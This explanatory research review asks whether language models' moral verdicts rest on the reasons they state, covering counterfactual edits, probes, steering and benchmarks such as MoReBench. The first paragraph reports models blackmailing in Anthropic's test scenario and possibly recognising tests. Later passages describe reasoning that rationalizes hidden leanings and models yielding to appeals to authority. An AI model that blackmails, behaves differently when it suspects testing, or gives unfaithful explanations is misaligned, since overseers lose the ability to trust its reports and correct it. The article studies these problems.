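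The fall in blackmail from 65% to 19% is probably less vulnerable to this problem than Anthropic's later results. Kutasov and colleagues mostly experimented on models pretrained before the company published the blackmail scenario, so those models couldn't have recognised it from their training data. They might still have suspected they were being tested, but probably to a similar degree before and after the new training. Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored zero for blackmail, but the newer models' training data may include the scenario, so part of that result could come from recognising the test. The company says its audits can't yet rule out situations in which Claude would take catastrophic action on its own.

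## Do models judge by the norms they state?

Anthropic's tests measure how often Claude misbehaves, but not whether the norms it cites are related to what it does. Researchers have studied that question in general-purpose models, often using Moral Stories, Social Chemistry and NormBank to test models rather than train them.

For these tests, a verdict counts as right if it matches people's judgement or a dataset's label. A stated reason is good if a thoughtful reader would accept it as support for the verdict, and faithful, as before, if it produced the verdict. Yu and colleagues cite earlier work on "moral hypocrisy" in models, meaning gaps between a model's abstract principles and its judgements of concrete cases.

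### How to test a stated reason

In one Moral Stories entry, Kent wants to make his yard more secure while his children play there. He installs cameras in the moral version and an electric fence that shocks one of the children in the immoral version. If a model says the fence is wrong because it could hurt his children, its verdict is right and its reason is good, but that doesn't show that the reason is faithful, meaning that it actually led the model to the verdict.

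The simplest test is to change the fact that the stated reason mentions, in this case by giving Kent no children. Kwon and colleagues used this test to check whether GPT-4 relied on the features it listed. An unchanged verdict counts against the stated reason but isn't conclusive, because the verdict may also have depended on a second reason, such as the danger to visitors. If the verdict changes, the children mattered, though perhaps not in the way the model described.

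Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, so researchers can also delete or replace that text. If the answer changes, the text influences it, but the original text could still have been misleading. A prompt in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) instructs models not to misrepresent their actual reasoning or leave out anything that affected the answer. Replacing the whole text can't reveal an omission, because the missing information was never in the text.

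A third test uses a probe, a simple classifier that predicts something from a model's activations, such as the moral theory the model is applying. An accurate probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. Goel, Das and Chopra (2026) demonstrated this in *Building Interpretable Models for Moral Decision-Making* with a tiny model trained on people's choices about whom a self-driving car should spare. From 45 of the model's neurons, they could predict with 95% accuracy which group its own moral weights favoured. But disabling those neurons reduced the model's agreement with the weights only from 92.1% to 90.8%. Always picking the more common side would give 77.7% agreement.

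Researchers can also intervene on the activations. Adding a direction to them tests whether it can change a verdict, and removing it tests whether the model normally relies on it. Adding a direction may change a verdict even when removing it does not.

### Scores on Moral Stories and Social Chemistry

*Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (Huang, Kwak and An, 2026) tested three models on 1,200 scenarios, 400 from each of three datasets. The models had to reason in four steps and then give a verdict.

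| Dataset | What the model had to choose | Guessing | GPT-5 | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral Stories | The more moral of two actions | 50% | 98.8% | 74.8% | 49.9% |
| ETHICS | One of two judgements | 50% | 67.4% | 58.4% | 59.9% |
| Social Chemistry | A rating from very bad to very good | 20% | 51.9% | 56.8% | 50.2% |

GPT-5 was nearly perfect on Moral Stories, but the task is easy because the writers designed one action to follow a norm and the other to break it. Qwen's result is suspiciously low, since Emelin and colleagues' fine-tuned RoBERTa, a far smaller model, reached 84% when given only the action. The prompt or the scoring may partly explain Qwen's result.

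The low Social Chemistry scores may understate how often models agree with the rules, because an answer counted as correct only if it matched the label exactly on a five-step scale. A model that answered "bad" when the label was "very bad" got no credit. The label is also usually one crowd worker's opinion, and it may not concern the action a model would naturally judge. In one published example, the situation is "saying no to being a bridesmaid at a friend's wedding". The rule is that people are expected to take part in big events in their friends' lives, and the label is "expected/OK". The label applies to taking part, so a model that rated the refusal as bad would agree with the rule but be marked wrong.

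Scores also depend on the method. In a pilot with 100 Social Chemistry items and a less structured prompt, GPT-5 scored only 30%. The scores measure how well a model reproduces one set of labels under one prompt. GPT-5's 52% therefore doesn't measure how often it is right about everyday morality, and its 98.8% doesn't show that it relied on the norms in Moral Stories. All three datasets are older than the models, so the models may have seen the answers in pretraining.

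### When a small edit changes the meaning

Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, applied the first kind of test to verdicts. They edited 30 short scenarios from earlier psychology studies, changing a few words in each, sometimes a single letter, so that the meaning changed a lot. The 374 participants rated either the original or the edited versions from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical), and four models rated both.

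| Original | Edited version | People's average rating | GPT-4o-mini's average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut off a local elder's beard to shame him | ...to shave him | −2.9 → 0.5 | −3.9 → −3.8 |
| Campaigned to release wrongfully convicted prisoners | ...rightfully convicted prisoners | 2.6 → −1.4 | 3.9 → 3.8 |
| Found an expensive briefcase and tried to locate its owner | ...its key | 3.4 → −0.5 | 3.6 → 3.7 |
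| Set traps to kill stray cats | ...to kill rats | −2.8 → 1.2 | −4.0 → −1.6 |

The models' ratings correlated with people's at 0.97 to 0.99 on the original scenarios, but at 0.46 to 0.64 on the edited ones. People's ratings moved by an average of 2.2 points, and the models' by 0.4 to 1.3.

The high correlations on the original scenarios were also easier to achieve than they look. People rated every original scenario as clearly bad or clearly good, with no average rating between −1.9 and 2.4, so a model could do very well just by sorting them into bad and good. The edited scenarios mostly fell in between, where a model has to work out what the action involves. If GPT-4o-mini had explained that shaving the elder was wrong because it humiliated him, that reason would have fitted the original scenario but not the edited one.

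The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-70B and CENTAUR, a version of that Llama model fine-tuned on people's answers in psychology experiments. Current models are far stronger and might notice the edits. Their judgments are stable under rewording, but this doesn't show that they would notice, because a model that ignored all small edits would be just as stable. Some edited sentences were also bizarre, such as one about rescuing a tree from an injured kitten, and people rated them very differently.

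Irrelevant text can also change a model's moral judgments. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) reports that adding irrelevant text with a negative tone to NormBank scenarios changed the probability that GPT-4.1 would answer "It's wrong" by an average of 35%. Neutral text changed it by 23%, so much of the effect came from adding any text at all. A model is unlikely to list an irrelevant passage among its reasons, so if the passage affected the verdict, even an otherwise sensible explanation would probably leave out one of the causes.

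### The dispute over MoReBench

Many dilemmas have no agreed verdict to score against, so *MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2025) graded models' reasoning instead. Fifty-three people with expertise in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for 1,000 dilemmas, at least 20 for each. In one dilemma, an AI chess tutor has to decide whether to give fewer hints to students who have come to depend on it. One criterion is whether the response considers that stunting the students' thinking would hurt their performance in tournaments.

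Each criterion has a weight from 1 to 3 for something a response should include, or from −1 to −3 for something it should avoid. A response satisfies a negative criterion by avoiding what it describes. The score is in effect the weighted share of criteria satisfied:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{total weight of satisfied criteria}}{\text{total weight of all criteria}}$$

Scores use the absolute values of the weights, and a response earns the points for a negatively weighted criterion by avoiding what it describes. If the weights are 3, 2 and −3, a response that meets the first criterion, misses the second and avoids the third scores (3 + 3)/8, or 75%. A language model checked the responses against the criteria, and it agreed with human experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other.

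The reasoning that 14 models wrote before answering scored 55% on average. It met 72 to 86% of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice, but only 27 to 65% of those about weighing considerations against each other logically. The scores had almost no relationship with the models' results in mathematics, coding or general reasoning.

The average is low partly because the researchers could not see some models' full reasoning. Companies such as Google and OpenAI typically publish only a summary. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 36% on its summarised reasoning and 74% on its final answers, so the summary probably omitted much of the model's reasoning. Across all 14 models, final answers averaged 72%.

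Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, object that the experts and the models had different tasks. The experts listed everything a good answer might mention, while the models had to write an answer, which will sensibly leave some considerations out. Zhu and Lazar also asked models to write criteria. The criteria from Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 covered 84 to 89% of what the human criteria covered, compared with 68 to 72% for the same models' ordinary answers.

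Zhu and Lazar also argue that many of the human criteria are too specific. Under the benchmark's instructions, criteria should cover points that most good responses would include, but a criterion about tournament results rewards one line of thought. They had GPT-5.4 find and rewrite criteria that broke this instruction, and a second model reviewed the changes. This altered 44% of the criteria and raised the average score of 13 models from 71% to 89%.

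Zhu and Lazar are right that the original scores don't show that models reason badly. A small comparison in the MoReBench study supports them. Experts wrote what they considered high-quality reasoning for 30 of the dilemmas, in about 500 words each, and it scored only 53 to 55%. That is about the same as the models' reasoning and well below the models' final answers, although those answers were usually longer and so could cover more points.

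But the new figures aren't strong evidence that models reason well either. Criteria written by Mistral 7B, a small and old model, covered 86% of the human ones, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro's did. Either small models can list nearly all the relevant considerations, or the test is too easy to separate good lists from mediocre ones. The rewritten criteria have a similar problem. Gemma 3 4B, another small model, scored 89% on them, close to Claude Opus 4.6's 90%. Making a criterion more general can remove demands that are difficult but fair, as well as unfair ones.

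Both sides are measuring how good a model's stated reasons are. A model could list every consideration in the chess case and then decide on some other basis. Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that their results don't settle whether models make judgements for the right reasons.

Readers can't easily detect such a gap. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) reports an experiment in which people read models' moral reasoning, some of it with errors inserted. Their trust depended more on whether they agreed with the verdict than on whether they spotted an error, and they noticed missing steps less reliably than contradictions or invented facts. Readers are therefore likely to miss it when an explanation leaves out what decided the verdict.

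### Does the written reasoning decide the verdict?

Chiu and colleagues tested this directly on the 30 dilemmas for which experts had argued both sides. They replaced a model's reasoning with an expert's and had the model answer again. The three models tested changed their choice in 81 to 92% of cases when the expert's reasoning supported the opposite action, and in 1 to 10% when it supported their original choice.

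Chiu and colleagues conclude that written reasoning is probably faithful in these dilemmas. The experiment shows that this reasoning strongly influences the model's choice. But an expert who argues for an action also makes the conclusion obvious, so a model could adopt the conclusion and ignore the argument. A stricter experiment would insert reasoning that raises different considerations without indicating which action to choose.

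The experiment also can't show why a model wrote its original reasoning. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) studied whether models decide before they reason, using a non-moral decision about whether to call an external tool. A probe could predict the decision with high confidence from activations recorded before the model produced any text. When the researchers altered those activations, the decision changed in 7 to 79% of examples, depending on the model and the test. The reasoning that followed often justified the new decision.

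The two results are compatible. An early leaning could influence what a model writes, and that text could then determine its verdict. Replacing the text would change the verdict, as Chiu and colleagues found, but the original text would still be partly a justification for the early leaning. For example, a model might have leaned towards condemning Kent's fence because of the word "electric", then written about his children and condemned the fence because of that argument.

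*Catching rationalization in the act* (2026) describes probes for detecting this pattern. In its experiments, the prompt hints at an answer, and the model sometimes defends that answer without mentioning the hint. The probes use activations from just before the reasoning starts to predict whether this will happen. The same method could be used on moral cases, for example by hinting at the user's opinion of the fence.

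Reasoning can also change what a model does for the better. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) tested models that judge an action one way and then act another. Asking two models to think about what was at stake before acting moved their choices back towards their own judgement, and did so more than a non-moral writing task of the same length. On one of the models, OLMo-3, just naming the relevant norm produced about a third of the effect. So stating a norm had some influence, at least in a small model, but most of the benefit came from further thought.

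How easily a model can be talked out of its verdict also indicates how much its reasons matter. Huang and colleagues took 40 pieces of reasoning by Llama and Qwen and tried three kinds of persuasion on each. After an appeal to authority, the models changed or modified their position in 95 to 100% of cases. An authority's opinion doesn't refute the argument that a fence could hurt a child, so a verdict that rested firmly on that argument should have survived more often. However, some of these changes were only modifications, and a model may be trained to defer to users and still give an honest account of its first judgement.

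### What probes have found

Huang and colleagues mainly studied which moral theories the models used as they reasoned. A scoring model divided 100 points among five theories for each of the four steps. The theories base the rightness of an action on duty, its consequences, the character it shows, whether anyone could reasonably reject the principle behind it, or the rules that self-interested people would agree on. The highest-scoring theory changed between consecutive steps 55 to 58% of the time, and it stayed the same throughout in only 16 to 18% of responses. The top score was often only about 35 points, so a small difference in scoring could look like a change of theory.

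A model that changes theories isn't necessarily reasoning badly or unfaithfully. In a separate experiment with six OpenAI models, restricting the models to a single theory lowered their accuracy from 60.8% to 53.4%. Huang and colleagues also report a "faithfulness" score, but it measures whether the scoring model rated each change of theory as justified. The score was only about 0.19 out of 1, while human annotators endorsed 94% of the changes they checked.

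The researchers then trained probes to predict the mix of theories from the activations of Llama and Qwen. The most accurate probes used layer 63 of 81 in Llama and layer 17 of 81 in Qwen, though many other layers worked nearly as well. The best probes' error was 17 to 22% lower than that of a baseline whose only input was which of the four steps was being analyzed. This improvement is modest. The activations also came from the end of each step, when the model had already written about duties or consequences, so the probes may simply have detected the subject of the text.

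Intervening on the models' activations was inconclusive. Before the intervention, both models were slightly more accurate when they kept to one theory. Adding a direction associated with consistent reasoning increased that advantage from 2.8 to 4.0 percentage points in Qwen but eliminated it in Llama, from 1.3 to −0.2. Only the altered models ran in a compressed form, which could account for some of these changes.

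In *Rule vs. Consequence*, Shi (2026) used a more controlled design with three smaller models. Most of the 1,452 examples come from ETHICS, Moral Stories and Social Chemistry. Some questions cite a rule, such as whether, given that it is good to care about others, it is acceptable for Caden to hug Adrian, who is having a panic attack. Others ask about effects, such as whether, considering those involved, it is acceptable for Vince, an accountant, to take money and hide the loss. In the main set, "acceptable" and "unacceptable" are correct equally often for each kind of question, so a probe can't identify rule questions just by detecting approval.

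Shi found one direction that separates rule questions from consequence questions and another that separates acceptable from unacceptable actions. In all three models, each direction had a correlation of at least 0.85 with its own distinction and close to zero with the other. Shi then added the first direction, $\hat{v}$, to the activations $h$ with a strength of $\alpha$, and measured the change in how strongly the model favoured accepting the action:

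$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha\hat{v} \qquad\qquad \text{LD} = \log \frac{P(\text{acceptable})}{P(\text{unacceptable})}$$

For rule questions about acceptable actions, the intervention raised the logit difference (LD) between "acceptable" and "unacceptable" in Qwen2.5-7B by an average of 2.0, which multiplies the odds of "acceptable" by about seven. For example, a 20% chance of "acceptable" against "unacceptable" would rise to about 65%. The intervention had more than twice the effect of adding a random direction.

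The two directions overlap more in their effects than in what they encode. Adding the rule-or-consequence direction made Qwen more accepting for all four combinations of question type and correct answer, although that direction carries almost no information about which actions are acceptable. Shi suggests that preference training may have taught the models to associate questions that cite a rule with permission.

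It is also uncertain how far the first direction captures a way of reasoning rather than just the wording of a question. On 32 new questions that Shi wrote by hand, the probe identified the type of question 59% of the time, hardly better than guessing, while a simple list of keywords was right 75% of the time. Removing the directions had almost no selective effect on the verdicts, so the model doesn't depend on them.

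Dasdan, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct*, explain why observing neurons can't settle whether a model judges by the norms it states. They recorded the most active neurons for 54 moral prompts and interpreted them using AI-written descriptions. About 5% of the neurons had descriptions related to ethics. In trolley problems, where someone can sacrifice one person to save five, the most active ethics-related neuron typically ranked third among all neurons, compared with ninth for other kinds of prompt. But a model could reason about ethics with neurons whose descriptions never mention it, and a highly active neuron might have no effect on the verdict.

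The check of Shi's that comes closest to testing faithfulness used questions that mentioned neither rules nor consequences. On these questions, the strength of the first direction had no detectable correlation (−0.06) with the kind of reasoning the model wrote. An auditor therefore couldn't use this direction to tell whether a model that cites a rule had actually judged by it.
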